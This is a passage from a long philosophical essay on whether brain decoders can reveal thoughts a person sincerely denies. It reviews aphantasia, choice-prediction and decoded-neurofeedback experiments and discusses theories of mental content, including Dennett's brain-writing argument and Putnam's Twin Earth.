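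Someone can reject the analogy and still think the visual information is present. In a review for the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, Bartolomeo (2026) concludes that people with lifelong aphantasia appear to have visual representations but impaired access to them.

### What unfelt images would have to do

There is little reason to think an unconscious image exists if it has no effects, so the missing responses in aphantasia are a problem for Nanay and for Michel and colleagues as well. If aphantasic people have unfelt images, it is unclear why their pupils do not shrink when they try to imagine a bright light, or why trying to imagine stripes does not affect what they see in binocular rivalry.

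Michel and colleagues answer that aphantasic participants may not have done what they were asked. A person who believes that she cannot form images may not try, especially without an incentive. Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, finds this unconvincing. In the pupil experiment, aphantasic participants' pupils grew when they had more things to imagine, which is a sign of effort. In the experiment with frightening stories, the researchers excluded trials in which people had not understood what they read. Aphantasic participants had no special incentive in Chang's experiment either, yet their attempts left decodable traces.

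In *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025) tested 89 aphantasic participants and 62 controls online without asking them to form images. Participants first saw red horizontal stripes and blue vertical stripes many times and named the color. Then a red or blue circle appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a striped patch, and they pressed a key to indicate the direction of the stripes. If a red circle automatically calls up an image of horizontal stripes, people should respond faster when horizontal stripes follow.

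Controls were about 30 milliseconds faster when the stripes matched the circle. Aphantasic participants were 2 milliseconds faster, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers explicitly told participants to imagine the stripes, controls were again about 30 milliseconds faster and aphantasic participants were 5 milliseconds faster. Purkart and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia cannot generate images, conscious or unconscious.

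That conclusion depends on whether the task tests imagery. People who showed a larger effect in one version did not tend to show a larger effect in the other, which is surprising if both measure the same ability. The effect without instructions did correlate with how vividly people said they could imagine, but only weakly (0.21). Mckilliam and Kirberg note that a surprising number of aphantasic people show significant priming by imagery, the general name for effects like these, in which imagining something influences what a person perceives or does next.

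Experiments with words give a different result. People generally respond faster to words they associate with more sensory and bodily experience. Some psychologists think this is because understanding a word involves partly re-creating such experiences in the brain, which they call simulation. In *Simulation in the 'Blind' mind*, Muraki and Pexman found the effect both in 104 aphantasic people and in 104 controls of similar age, gender and education. They suggest that aphantasic people may have unconscious imagery in the form of simulation.

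This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people may just know more about words with rich sensory associations. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* considers a similar alternative for another word task, that aphantasic people might have relied on factual knowledge without simulating anything. Purkart's experiment tests for an image of particular stripes, while Muraki and Pexman's experiment concerns word meanings in general, so a person could show the effect in Muraki and Pexman's experiment without showing the one in Purkart's.

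### Images without pictures

Phillips thinks both sides have treated imagery as a single ability. He distinguishes visual-object imagery, which includes color, brightness and the detailed look of things, from spatial imagery, which represents locations, directions and shapes schematically. Spatial imagery may not be visual at all. You can imagine where the light switch is in a dark room without imagining what it looks like, or imagine turning a block over in your hand.

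On his view, most people diagnosed with aphantasia lack visual-object imagery but have conscious spatial imagery. They use this spatial imagery to rotate shapes and remember tilts, and they truthfully answer "no image" when a questionnaire asks how closely their image of a sunrise resembles seeing one. Their pupils do not shrink when they try to imagine something bright, because they do not imagine brightness, and trying to imagine a red or green pattern does not affect binocular rivalry, because they do not imagine color. In several studies, aphantasic people rated their spatial imagery at least as highly as controls did. In one study, aphantasic participants who drew scenes from memory included fewer objects than controls but put them in the right places.

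This is the simplest explanation of the older findings, and it can account for part of what Chang and colleagues found. A schematic sense of which way the stripes run could produce decodable brain activity that does not resemble the activity produced by seeing colored stripes. Phillips does not claim that Chang's results prove this, only that the representations may differ from other people's in content or format and may not be specifically visual. Neither his view nor the others obviously predict stronger signals on the wrong side of the brain.

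Purkart's results are harder for Phillips to explain. Half of the patches were black, so participants only had to judge whether the lines were horizontal or vertical, and spatial imagery is supposed to represent direction. Aphantasic participants still showed no effect. Phillips could reply that a colored circle does not automatically call up a spatial image. Aphantasic participants also scored lower than controls for spatial imagery, by 41 points to 46 out of 75, although the gap for visual-object imagery was about five times as large. Horikawa's finding is also hard for Phillips to explain if the features Horikawa decoded include ones that a purely schematic image would leave out.

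Aphantasia probably has more than one explanation, since people who score low on the questionnaire vary widely. It is therefore risky to draw a conclusion about any one of them from a group average, and even riskier to draw one from a decoder's output.

### What the decoder's accuracy leaves open

Suppose a woman reports no mental images, a man has vivid ones, and a classifier using brain activity is right 70 percent of the time about which pattern each of them is trying to imagine. Each of the following explanations of her report would be compatible with that figure.

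| Explanation | What the classifier may be responding to | Is "I have no image" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual use of words | A felt image | No, in the usual sense of "image" |
| Faulty introspection | A felt image that she overlooks | No |
| Unconscious imagery | An image that she does not feel | Yes, if she means the experience |
| Other strategies | Effects of thinking about the pattern in words or concepts | Yes |
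| Spared spatial imagery | A felt but schematic sense of direction or layout | Yes, if she means a picture |

Raising the accuracy to 95 percent would not help choose between the five explanations, because accuracy measures how well brain activity distinguishes one pattern from another, and all five allow for activity that does so. More useful evidence came from testing whether the activity resembles that of seeing, whether it varies with how well people remember, and whether it has the effects on the body and on perception that images usually have.

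The same would be true of Ana's decoder. Even if it reliably detected that her brain activity was related to calling her brother, she might have been picturing his face, feeling vaguely guilty, or remembering an old phone number. Only one of the five explanations of aphantasia involves a mental state that the person does not feel, and that state is an image of something the person already knows they are thinking about.

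## Brain patterns that come before awareness or never reach it

Unlike people with aphantasia, Ana denies that the topic was on her mind at all. Researchers have studied cases closer to hers by predicting choices and mental images seconds before people report them, training people to produce a brain pattern without telling them what it stands for, and interrupting people who hadn't noticed that their minds had wandered.

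### Predicting a choice

In the 1980s Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that a slow electrical signal in the brain began a few hundred milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* points out that such a signal might help cause a decision without favoring any option. Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people two buttons to test whether early brain activity does favor one option (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, 2008).

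Participants lay in a scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed the left or the right button, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They nearly always reported deciding within a second of the press. The researchers screened 36 people, scanned 14 who used both buttons about equally, and analyzed the data from 12.

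A classifier could predict which button a person would press from activity in frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the neural activity may have come up to ten seconds before the decision. The classifier's accuracy was around 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, according to Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*. The motor cortex carried information about the choice only around the time of the press, which suggests that people had not secretly picked a button early and waited.

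In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached up to 57 percent accuracy in 11 people. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they had been thinking about. Most remembered nothing in particular, some mentioned the letters or everyday matters, and nobody mentioned the decisions. Bode and colleagues concluded that the early activity was unconscious. But participants were summing up a whole session from memory, and only two of the 11 said they had never decided early and then waited.

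### How 60 percent can arise without a decision

People are bad at choosing randomly, and a classifier can exploit that. Here is an invented series of ten presses:

left, right, left, right, right, left, right, left, left, right

The person presses each of two buttons five times, but a program that always guesses the opposite of the last press is right seven times out of nine without any brain data. If a scan contains a trace of the last press, a classifier could learn the same rule and appear to predict the next press.

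Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, ran the button task on 20 students without a scanner. In the 12 who met Soon's criterion for balanced choices, the previous press predicted the next with 61.6 percent accuracy. When they included all but one student, whose choices were too lopsided to analyze, accuracy fell to 55.4 percent, which was not reliably better than chance. Selecting people with balanced choices may favor those who alternate. The criterion would also admit someone who pressed left 12 times and right 20 times, and always guessing "right" for that person would be correct 62.5 percent of the time.

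Allefeld and colleagues, including members of the original team, then analyzed the choices from 2008 and found that the previous press alone predicted the next with 64 percent accuracy.

This doesn't prove that the scanner was picking up the last press. The brain-based predictions used activity averaged over many presses, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The predictive information also grew with time since the previous press, whereas a leftover trace should fade. The team later defended its interpretation in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), and Lages and Jaworska themselves say their results are not enough to dismiss the original finding. However, averaging removes noise, so accuracy for a single press is probably below 60 percent.

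Even if the signal does concern the coming choice, it might only bias that choice. For example, activity in frontopolar cortex might randomly lean left or right before each press. If the lean determined the choice on 20 trials out of 100 and had no influence on the other 80, it would still match the choice on half of those 80 by chance. The lean would then match the choice on 20 + 40 = 60 trials. A decoder that detected the lean perfectly would be 60 percent accurate, although the person had not decided anything when it made its prediction.

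Such a lean could influence the choice unusually easily in this task, because participants had no reason to prefer either button. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* raises this concern about the whole line of research, which mostly studies arbitrary choices without consequences. In a 2008 press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Soon's team said it did not yet know where in the brain the final decision occurs, or whether a person could still reverse a choice that these regions had prepared.

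Bode and colleagues also found that the activity patterns became more alike from one moment to the next as the decision approached. They suggest that an unconscious intention was gradually taking shape. This gradual change fits a process leading up to a decision better than a decision already made but not yet conscious.

Predicting a thought more accurately from earlier brain activity would not settle whether the person was already thinking it. Just as water heating in a kettle will reliably boil but is not boiling yet, the activity could reliably lead to a thought that has not yet begun.

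### Predicting an image

Mental images are more like thoughts than button presses are. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, asked 14 people to choose which of two patterns of colored stripes to imagine, such as green horizontal or red vertical. Participants pressed the same button whichever pattern they chose, as soon as they had chosen. They then imagined the pattern for ten seconds, reported which one it was, and rated how vivid it had been.

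A classifier using V1 activity identified the pattern better than chance up to 11 seconds before the button press. V1 activity before the choice also predicted whether the coming image would be relatively vivid or faint, with 62 percent accuracy compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Participants switched patterns on about 59 percent of trials, so habit could again explain some of this. To rule it out, Koenig-Robert and Pearson trained a second classifier on scans of people looking at stripes while concentrating on another task. That classifier could not have learned anything about the order of people's choices. When they applied it to the ten seconds before each choice, it still predicted the choice modestly better than chance in V1, though not in the other three visual areas they tested. Some of the early activity therefore resembled the activity produced by seeing the stripes, which makes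 it a better candidate for a mental image than any activity found in the button experiments.

The timing is harder to interpret. Participants took only 5.5 seconds on average to choose, so a point 11 seconds before the choice would often fall in the rest period before the trial began. They were supposed to keep the stripes out of their minds during that period, but four admitted that they sometimes couldn't. One way they dealt with an unwanted pattern was to choose the other one. The results were similar when the researchers left these four people out.

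Participants might also have started imagining before they pressed the button. Eight of them returned for a test using binocular rivalry, in which people are more likely to see a pattern the longer they have imagined it. If they had been starting early, the images they chose freely should have had a stronger effect than images they formed on cue, but the effect was weaker. Koenig-Robert and Pearson still do not rule out that participants started imagining early when they were in the scanner, and they take no position on whether people were aware of anything before they chose.

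Their preferred explanation is that faint visual representations of the stripes fluctuate spontaneously, and that people tend to choose the pattern whose representation is stronger at the time. The choice itself could be conscious. Some participants said that on certain trials, one of the patterns just popped into their minds.

If this is right, V1 was representing red stripes before the person chose them, and perhaps green ones too, but more weakly. It would be odd to say the person was already thinking of red stripes. Participants also didn't deny it, because nobody asked them on each trial whether they had been imagining something before they chose.

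Ana's decoder could make a similar mistake if it had learned to recognize activity that tends to come before thoughts about family. It might output "I should call my brother" when she was not yet thinking this but probably would soon, in which case her "no" would be true.

### Rewarding people for a pattern they cannot identify

In decoded neurofeedback, researchers reward people in a scanner whenever their brain activity moves toward a chosen pattern, but don't tell them what the pattern represents. This lets the researchers test whether producing the pattern has any effect, which they can't learn from prediction alone.

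Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, recruited 17 people who strongly feared at least two kinds of animal, such as spiders and snakes. A computer randomly picked one of two fears as the target and kept the other for comparison. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which fear was the target.

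The researchers built each participant's decoder from the brain responses of 29 other people who had looked at pictures of the target animal. They translated these responses into the participant's brain patterns by comparing how the participant and the others responded to 39 other kinds of animals and objects. The decoders distinguished pictures of the target from other pictures with an average accuracy of 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

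On each trial, participants spent six seconds trying to "activate a pattern in their brain" however they liked. A disk then appeared on the screen. The more strongly the decoder's output indicated the target animal, the bigger the disk and the more money they earned. They did this on five days, and their scores rose above chance.

The researchers also showed participants pictures of both feared animals before and after the training. Afterward, pictures of the target animal made them sweat less and produced a weaker response in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in reacting to threats. Responses to the other animal did not change significantly.

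When participants had to say which of the two animals had been the target, eight of the 17 (47 percent) were right. We would expect that from guessing, but it is weak evidence that nobody knew. If three people had known and the other 14 had guessed, the chance of eight or fewer correct answers would still be about one in five. The participants' descriptions of what they did to enlarge the disk are more informative, and generally had nothing to do with the target.

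*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias, who did not see their feared animals while the researchers built the decoders. The researchers had planned for 30 people, assigned 23 to one, three or five sessions, and could analyze the main result for 18. Participants said they had thought about family and friends, remembered the past, imagined exercising or riding a rollercoaster, done mental arithmetic, or pictured the disk growing. None reported thinking about either of the two animals, and they could not identify the target afterwards.

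The amygdala response again fell more for the target animal (0.60 units) than for the comparison animal (0.43 units), but by the end the two responses were almost the same. The computer also picked the phobia with the most accurate decoder as the target, so this time the choice was not random. The evidence that the effect is specific to one animal is therefore weaker than in 2018. The researchers could not test for a change in sweating because the nine people with usable recordings had shown no clear sweating response to their feared animals to begin with. Participants reported being as afraid of the pictures as before.

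### Whether they were thinking of spiders

Suppose the target was spiders and a participant earned a large disk while remembering a rollercoaster. The decoder's output favored "spider", but she would sincerely deny having thought of one. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Ana's case.

A large disk can appear even when her brain is not in the state it is in when she sees a spider. In the earlier example with two recording sites, the average scan for a face was (8, 3), and the classifier's score for "face" depended on how far the first number exceeded the second. A scan at (5, 0) is a different pattern but would get the same score, because the difference is also 5. The 2018 decoders each used about 142 voxels, so far more patterns could produce a high score, and some of them might have more to do with rollercoasters than with spiders.

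But the amygdala's response later changed more for the target animal, which would be a strange coincidence if the pattern had no connection with that animal. Participants may well have activated part of what their brains use to recognize spiders. However, *Computational methods in social neuroscience* describes the method as one in which people learn to evoke a pattern that normally accompanies *seeing* a spider. A person can activate part of the brain's system for recognizing spiders without judging them, fearing them or wondering about them.

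The pattern also seems to have been cut off from much of the rest of the brain. When people looked at pictures of the animal, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues could estimate the pattern's strength from activity in many regions, including the amygdala. During the training, they could estimate it mainly from visual areas near where they measured the pattern. A phobic person who thinks of a spider would normally have some reaction, but these participants felt no distress. According to Cushing and colleagues, the earlier experiment indicated that the pattern by itself does not activate the amygdala.

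At most, then, the participant's visual system was representing something spider-like without her knowledge, so I would not say that she was thinking of spiders. How the training works is also unclear. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, which pools data from five such studies, calls the mechanism "rather elusive".

### Thoughts that people have not noticed

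Someone can read half a page while planning dinner and only then realize that she has taken in nothing. This is mind-wandering, a shift of attention from the task at hand to unrelated thoughts. According to *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex dampens mind-wandering*, mind-wandering makes people process outside events less well and perform worse at the task.

Researchers catch such thoughts by interrupting people. *Neural Correlates of Ongoing Conscious Experience* describes an experiment in which Kalina Christoff and colleagues scanned people during a monotonous task that required them to respond to some items but not others. The task stopped at random moments, and participants reported what kind of experience they had just been having. The researchers could then compare brain activity before reports of mind-wandering and before reports of concentration.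 The paper links both thoughts unrelated to the task and thoughts independent of what the person is perceiving to activity in the default network, a set of brain regions that tend to be more active when people have nothing particular to do.

These comparisons concern kinds of thinking. Default network activity may be a sign that a person's mind is wandering, but it doesn't show whether she is thinking about dinner or her brother. So these comparisons don't measure whether particular thoughts can be decoded more accurately than chance.

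A reader who hasn't noticed her mind wandering may still have felt every moment of it. While planning dinner, she may have pictured the fridge, heard herself list ingredients and worried about the time, without thinking "I am planning dinner instead of reading." If someone asks, she can usually say that she was planning dinner. Ana was asked and said no, so she is unlike a reader who merely failed to notice.

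It is also hard to establish that someone had not noticed what she was thinking. The interruption draws her attention to the thought, and she then has to judge from memory whether she was already aware of it. She could easily get that wrong in either direction.

Researchers sometimes infer mind-wandering from people's behavior as well. *Dissociation of Subjectively Reported and Behaviorally Indexed Mind Wandering* uses EEG to compare mind-wandering that people reported with mind-wandering that the researchers inferred from behavior. The two were associated with different brain rhythms. Both showed signs of involving the default network, but only by a lenient statistical standard. Someone who performs badly and then insists that she was concentrating might have had a thought she didn't notice or has already forgotten, or she might have been sleepy. Her mistake is evidence of a lapse in attention,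 but it provides little evidence of what, if anything, she was thinking.

### What each pattern did

A thought normally has effects. If Ana was thinking that she should call her brother, we would expect the thought to distract her, remind her of related things or make her more likely to reach for her phone. In the choice and imagery experiments, the early patterns predicted what people later did or imagined. The patterns may have helped to cause this, but the researchers did not test that by altering them.

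Neurofeedback does provide evidence of causation, especially in the 2018 study, where the computer chose the target at random. Oddly, the training made people less reactive to the animal, whereas thinking about something frightening usually provokes a reaction at the time. A pattern is not a thought about spiders just because it changes how someone responds to them, since a drug could also calm that response.

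Mind-wandering interferes with what a person is doing, much as we would expect of a thought that occupies her. But people generally acknowledge these thoughts when asked. The interference also doesn't reveal what the thought is about, since planning dinner and worrying about a brother could both make a person miss the same item.

An experiment closer to Ana's case would interrupt people during a task just after a decoder had detected a particular thought. Researchers would look for effects that depend on what the thought is about. After a thought about family, for example, people might make more mistakes on family words than on equally common food words. If such effects appeared even when people said they had not had the thought, it would be much harder to dismiss the decoder's output as a forecast or a fragment of visual processing.

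## What gives a brain state its meaning

Even if the decoder's sentence came partly from a real pattern in Ana's brain rather than from the language model alone, someone would still have to show that the pattern meant *I should call my brother*. Ana's brain may use the pattern as a sign of something else, or not use it at all.

### Information that the brain does not use

Brain activity carries information about something if the two vary together, so that knowing one helps predict the other. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense, even though nothing in the tree uses them. Brain activity represents something only if the brain also uses the activity to stand for it.

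Many neuroscientists treat what they can decode from brain activity as strong evidence of what that activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. A classifier uses any difference that separates the training scans, and researchers rarely know which difference it used.

This is so even in V1, one of the best understood parts of the brain. Cells that respond to the same tilt of a line are grouped in columns. These columns are narrower than a typical voxel, so each voxel contains cells that respond to different tilts. Classifiers can still identify a line's tilt from fMRI data. Each voxel may contain slightly more cells of one kind than another, or the classifier may rely on large-scale irregularities in how V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the pattern. The brain need not use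 any of these features of the signal to work out the tilt.

Higher decoding accuracy does not show what a brain area represents. In one experiment, a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area that specializes in motion. Decoding can also fail when an area's neurons do carry the information. Single neurons in one part of a macaque's brain clearly distinguish whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI scans of the same area.

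A decoder can also succeed when it assumes a code that the brain doesn't use. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers (ones and zeros) from features of their decimal form. A decoder that works with English sentences might likewise succeed on a brain that contains nothing like a sentence.

### Testing whether the brain uses a pattern

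The most direct test is to change the pattern and see what else changes. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, cites the locust, whose nervous system carries accurate information about the position of its wings. When researchers replaced this signal with a random one, the locust flew as well as before, so it apparently makes no use of the information.

Ana's experimenters could try suppressing her pattern. If nothing changed, the pattern might do nothing, or another part of her brain might have compensated. If something changed, that would be good evidence that the pattern has the supposed content only if the change fit that content, as with the neurofeedback for fears.

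Mistakes provide another test. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode the kind of shape from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. They could decode it from the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the later area. Ana's experimenters could likewise ask her to call various relatives and look for times when the decoder outputs the wrong one. Suppose Ana means to call her brother but taps her sister's name. If the decoder output "sister" just before the tap, her brain is probably using what the decoder picked up.

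Even a pattern of brain activity that predicts behavior may not guide it. Activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but later areas may have to transform the information before the person can act on it. Likewise, the retina's output cells carry all the visual information a person gets about a face, but not in a form that lets another neuron directly decode whose face it is.

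For this reason, Ritchie and colleagues want evidence that the arrangement of the patterns explains the details of people's behavior. In the earlier example with two recording sites, the boundary between faces and houses was the line A = B. A scan at (8, 3) lies about 3.5 units from that line, and a scan at (6, 5) lies only 0.7 units from it. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should take longer to classify the picture that produced the second scan. Two studies of how people categorize objects found this relationship between distance and response time, but nobody has comparable evidence for a stray thought about a brother.

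### Four accounts of content

Suppose Ana's pattern passes such tests, so that some part of her brain uses it as a sign of something. Philosophers disagree about what makes it a sign of one thing rather than another.

The simplest proposal, causal covariation, is that a pattern means whatever regularly causes it. Say the pattern has occurred 100 times in Ana's life, 80 times because she saw or heard her brother and 20 times because she saw a neighbor who looks like him from behind. The pattern covaries better with "my brother or that neighbor" than with *brother*, and if it means the former, it has never been wrong. Covariation alone therefore can't account for error, though we would like to say that the pattern means *brother* and was wrong 20 times. It also has trouble explaining the rest of the decoder's sentence, since a brother can cause activity in the visual system, but it is hard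 to see how an obligation to call him could.

Accounts based on biological function allow for error. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a pattern's function could be to indicate Ana's brother even when the neighbor sets it off. Many neuroscientists hold a view like that of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued that a representation is a state whose function is to carry certain information. The philosopher Adam Pautz describes a program that would reduce all content to relations of information and function between the brain and the world.

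Evolution can't have given Ana a pattern for this particular brother, so the pattern's function would have to come from learning. Her brain would have kept using the pattern because the pattern had tracked him, and today's scan does not record that history. If an exact duplicate of Ana had formed by chance a minute ago, its scan would look the same, but its pattern would have no history and so, on this view, no content. Some people find that absurd, because the duplicate would talk about "my brother" exactly as Ana does.

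On another view, a state's content depends on its role in inference. If the pattern means that Ana should call her brother, it should combine with her belief that he works until six and lead her to plan a call for the evening. If it means that he should call her, it should lead her to wait. This account handles whole sentences, including the word "should", much better than covariation does. But it is hard to say which inferences matter. If they all do, the meaning of Ana's thought changes whenever she learns something about her brother, and two people hardly ever think the same thing. If only some do, we need a principle for choosing them.

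Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, suggests that a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes, its role in inference or its other effects. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purpose of the research, and there is no fixed minimum. By this standard, a neuroscientist could correctly say that the pattern represents that Ana should call her brother, although it resembled that belief far too little to be one.

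Donald Davidson and Lewis begin with the whole person. Lewis's problem was to take all the physical facts about an imagined man, Karl, and work out the rest, including his beliefs and desires. The best solution is roughly the one in which Karl's beliefs best fit his evidence and his actions best serve his desires. On this view, a single brain pattern gets its meaning from its place in that solution. Lewis later wrote in a postscript that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since there are others of Karl's kind. So what a brain state does in other people may help determine what it means in Karl.

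Such an interpretation has to explain Ana's "no." Her standing belief that she should call her brother already explains why she would agree that she ought to. Adding an occurrent thought makes her answer harder to understand, so the thought has to explain something the belief does not, perhaps why she glanced toward her phone. Several interpretations may also be equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy of interpretation means that no assignment of meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct.

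All four accounts appeal to something outside the recording, whether causes, history, other mental states or the person's whole life. (Some philosophers hold that what a thought feels like supplies its content, which would rule out an unfelt thought from the start.)

### Whether the brain contains sentences

A decoder's output looks like a transcript, which can suggest that thoughts are written in the brain in a code that scientists could crack. Dennett calls this the brain-writing hypothesis. In his example, an art critic named Sam praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are poor and want to help his son, or love may have blinded him to their faults. Everything he does fits both explanations, and he would never admit to thinking the paintings are poor. If scientists could learn the code from beliefs that Sam expresses openly, perhaps they could use it to find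 out what he really believes about the paintings.

Dennett suspects that the hypothesis is incoherent, though he admits he has no proof. For it to hold, he says, the code must have a grammar, so that someone who knows some of its sentences can work out new ones. Instruments must be able to tell its symbols apart. The brain must have a mechanism that reads the writing and connects it to action. The sentences must also mostly fit with one another and with what the person says and does.

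To show why a grammar matters, Dennett describes a row of nine light bulbs, each on or off, which can form 512 patterns. If the patterns stand for the numbers from 0 to 511 in binary, anyone who learns the system can read a pattern they have never seen. If someone assigns the numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but knowing 511 of the meanings helps with the last one only by elimination.

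Real decoders can describe stories and videos that were not in their training data, so the brain's code can't be entirely like the random bulbs. But this may work because similar meanings produce similar activity, and that wouldn't require the brain to have anything like a grammar. In that case, a decoder might easily confuse "I should call my brother" with "My brother should call me".

Dennett also imagines a surgeon who tries to write the belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into Tom's brain. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom says that he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom might be startled and realize that he has no brother. Or he might say that he doesn't know the name, and then insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, the surgeon has not given him the belief. In a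 later version, in *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett adds that the patient might make up a name for the brother and a job as a taxi driver, in which case the surgeon has created a whole cluster of beliefs.

Storage is a further problem. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett replies that he knows more than a thousand things about salt alone, including that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. The brain can't store a sentence for each of these, so it must derive most of them when needed. It must also hold some information in another form, because if it stored the rules for deriving them as sentences too, it would need further rules for using those, and so on forever.

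These arguments are strong against the idea that the brain stores beliefs in brain writing, but as Dennett himself says, they are much weaker against the idea that occurrent thoughts take that form. A judgment that someone is making now has a definite wording and structure, and a brain with a grammar could produce any one of infinitely many judgments without storing them all. So Ana's decoder targets the kind of thought most likely to be in brain writing.

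Dennett also thinks that people have authority over the content of their own judgments and that they can think only one thought at a time. Both claims favor Ana. If he is right about the second, and Ana was thinking about the scanner's noise, she could not have been thinking about her brother at the same moment. He does not argue for this limit, though, and anyone who believes in unfelt thoughts will probably reject it.

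Much later, Dennett compared interpreting a brain structure in mental terms to adding a comment to lines of computer code. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) quotes him saying that a good interpretation gives "an illuminating label, not a translation". On this view, "I should call my brother" might usefully describe what part of Ana's brain was doing, even if nothing there corresponded to the individual words.

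### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a more radical doubt. He said nothing seemed more natural to him than the idea that no brain process corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off the brain. He dictated this remark in late 1947, according to the philosopher James Klagge, and it later appeared in *Zettel*, a collection of his notes. In the passage, which Richard McDonough quotes, Wittgenstein assumes that impulses leave the brain when he talks or writes, but asks why this order should continue toward the center and not arise "out of chaos". He imagines plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as their parent, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant that grows from it. To know what will grow, you would need to know the seed's history.

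*A Gestalt-Model of Zettel 608* (2016) reports that most scholars think the "chaos" Wittgenstein mentions is in the brain. The paper argues that he meant the varied activities of human life, from which thought emerges somewhat as an image emerges from scattered perceptions.

The evidence counts against Wittgenstein's remark as a conjecture about the brain. The experiments on inner speech recorded from motor cortex, so they may have picked up the outgoing impulses that he accepted. But Horikawa's decoder could describe remembered videos without using the brain's language areas, so the order does continue deeper in the brain. His point about history is harder to dismiss. If two seeds can be alike inside and still be seeds of different plants, perhaps two people's brains can be alike while their thoughts differ.

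### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argued for something close to this in the 1970s with a thought experiment called Twin Earth. His best-known example is water, but Rainey, in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, tells the story with gold. Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

1. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the yellow metal people there call "gold" has a different chemical structure.
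2. Ana has a duplicate on Twin Earth whose brain is in exactly the same state as hers. Neither of them knows any chemistry.
3. Each has a thought that she would express as "My ring is gold."
4. Ana's thought is true only if her ring is made of Earth's gold. Her duplicate's thought is true only if her ring is made of the Twin Earth metal.
5. Thoughts that are true under different conditions have different contents.
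6. So two identical brains can have different thoughts, and the brain alone does not determine what someone is thinking.

If someone secretly swapped the rings, both thoughts would become false, even if nothing in either brain changed. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". The view that a thought's content depends partly on the person's surroundings is now called externalism.

People who have never heard of atomic structure can be wrong about whether a ring is gold, which suggests that the word refers to a particular substance and not merely to anything that looks like it. This is evidence against one possible objection to step 4, that both women just mean "shiny yellow metal".

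Tyler Burge extended the argument from the natural world to other people. In Rainey's version, Donald has gout and believes he does not have arthritis. He is wrong, because doctors count gout as a kind of arthritis. If his community used "arthritis" only for other joint inflammations, Donald could have the same brain and the same history of sensations, but his belief would be true.

Rainey concludes that we should speak of "mental state prediction" rather than mind reading, because brain data alone are not enough to identify mental content. But scientists can add what they know about the person's surroundings. A photograph of an identical twin might not show which twin it is, but you can tell if you know that the other was abroad that day. Ana's experimenters, for example, know that she lives on Earth, speaks their language and has a brother.

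Externalism is even less of a problem for the sentence Ana's decoder produced. Her duplicate has a different brother, so the two women would be thinking of different men. A decoder on each planet would output "I should call my brother", and both outputs could be correct, because "I" and "my brother" refer to different people in each woman's thought. The argument shows that the brain does not constitute the content by itself, which leaves open whether a brain recording can help to settle what the content is. Wenzel makes the related point in *Does Thought Happen In The Brain?* that thought is in the brain, but we need more than the brain to read it.

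Another reply is that the duplicates share a narrower kind of content that the brain does fix. We can think of narrow content as a rule that takes a person's surroundings and gives the ordinary content of the thought:

f(Earth) = the ring is made of gold
f(Twin Earth) = the ring is made of the Twin Earth metal

The shared rule would explain why the two women behave alike, for example by taking their rings to a jeweler when they need money. In his autonomy argument, Stich drew the more drastic conclusion that if psychology should explain behavior by what such duplicates have in common, it should not use ordinary mental content at all. Using narrow content avoids this conclusion, but narrow content is difficult to put into words because an ordinary sentence about gold is about the metal on Earth. If a decoder did read narrow content, its output in plain English would therefore include information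 that the decoder had not read.

### Information cut off from belief

A state can have a clear content and help produce behavior without being a belief. Such states help to cause beliefs, and Stich calls them subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief".

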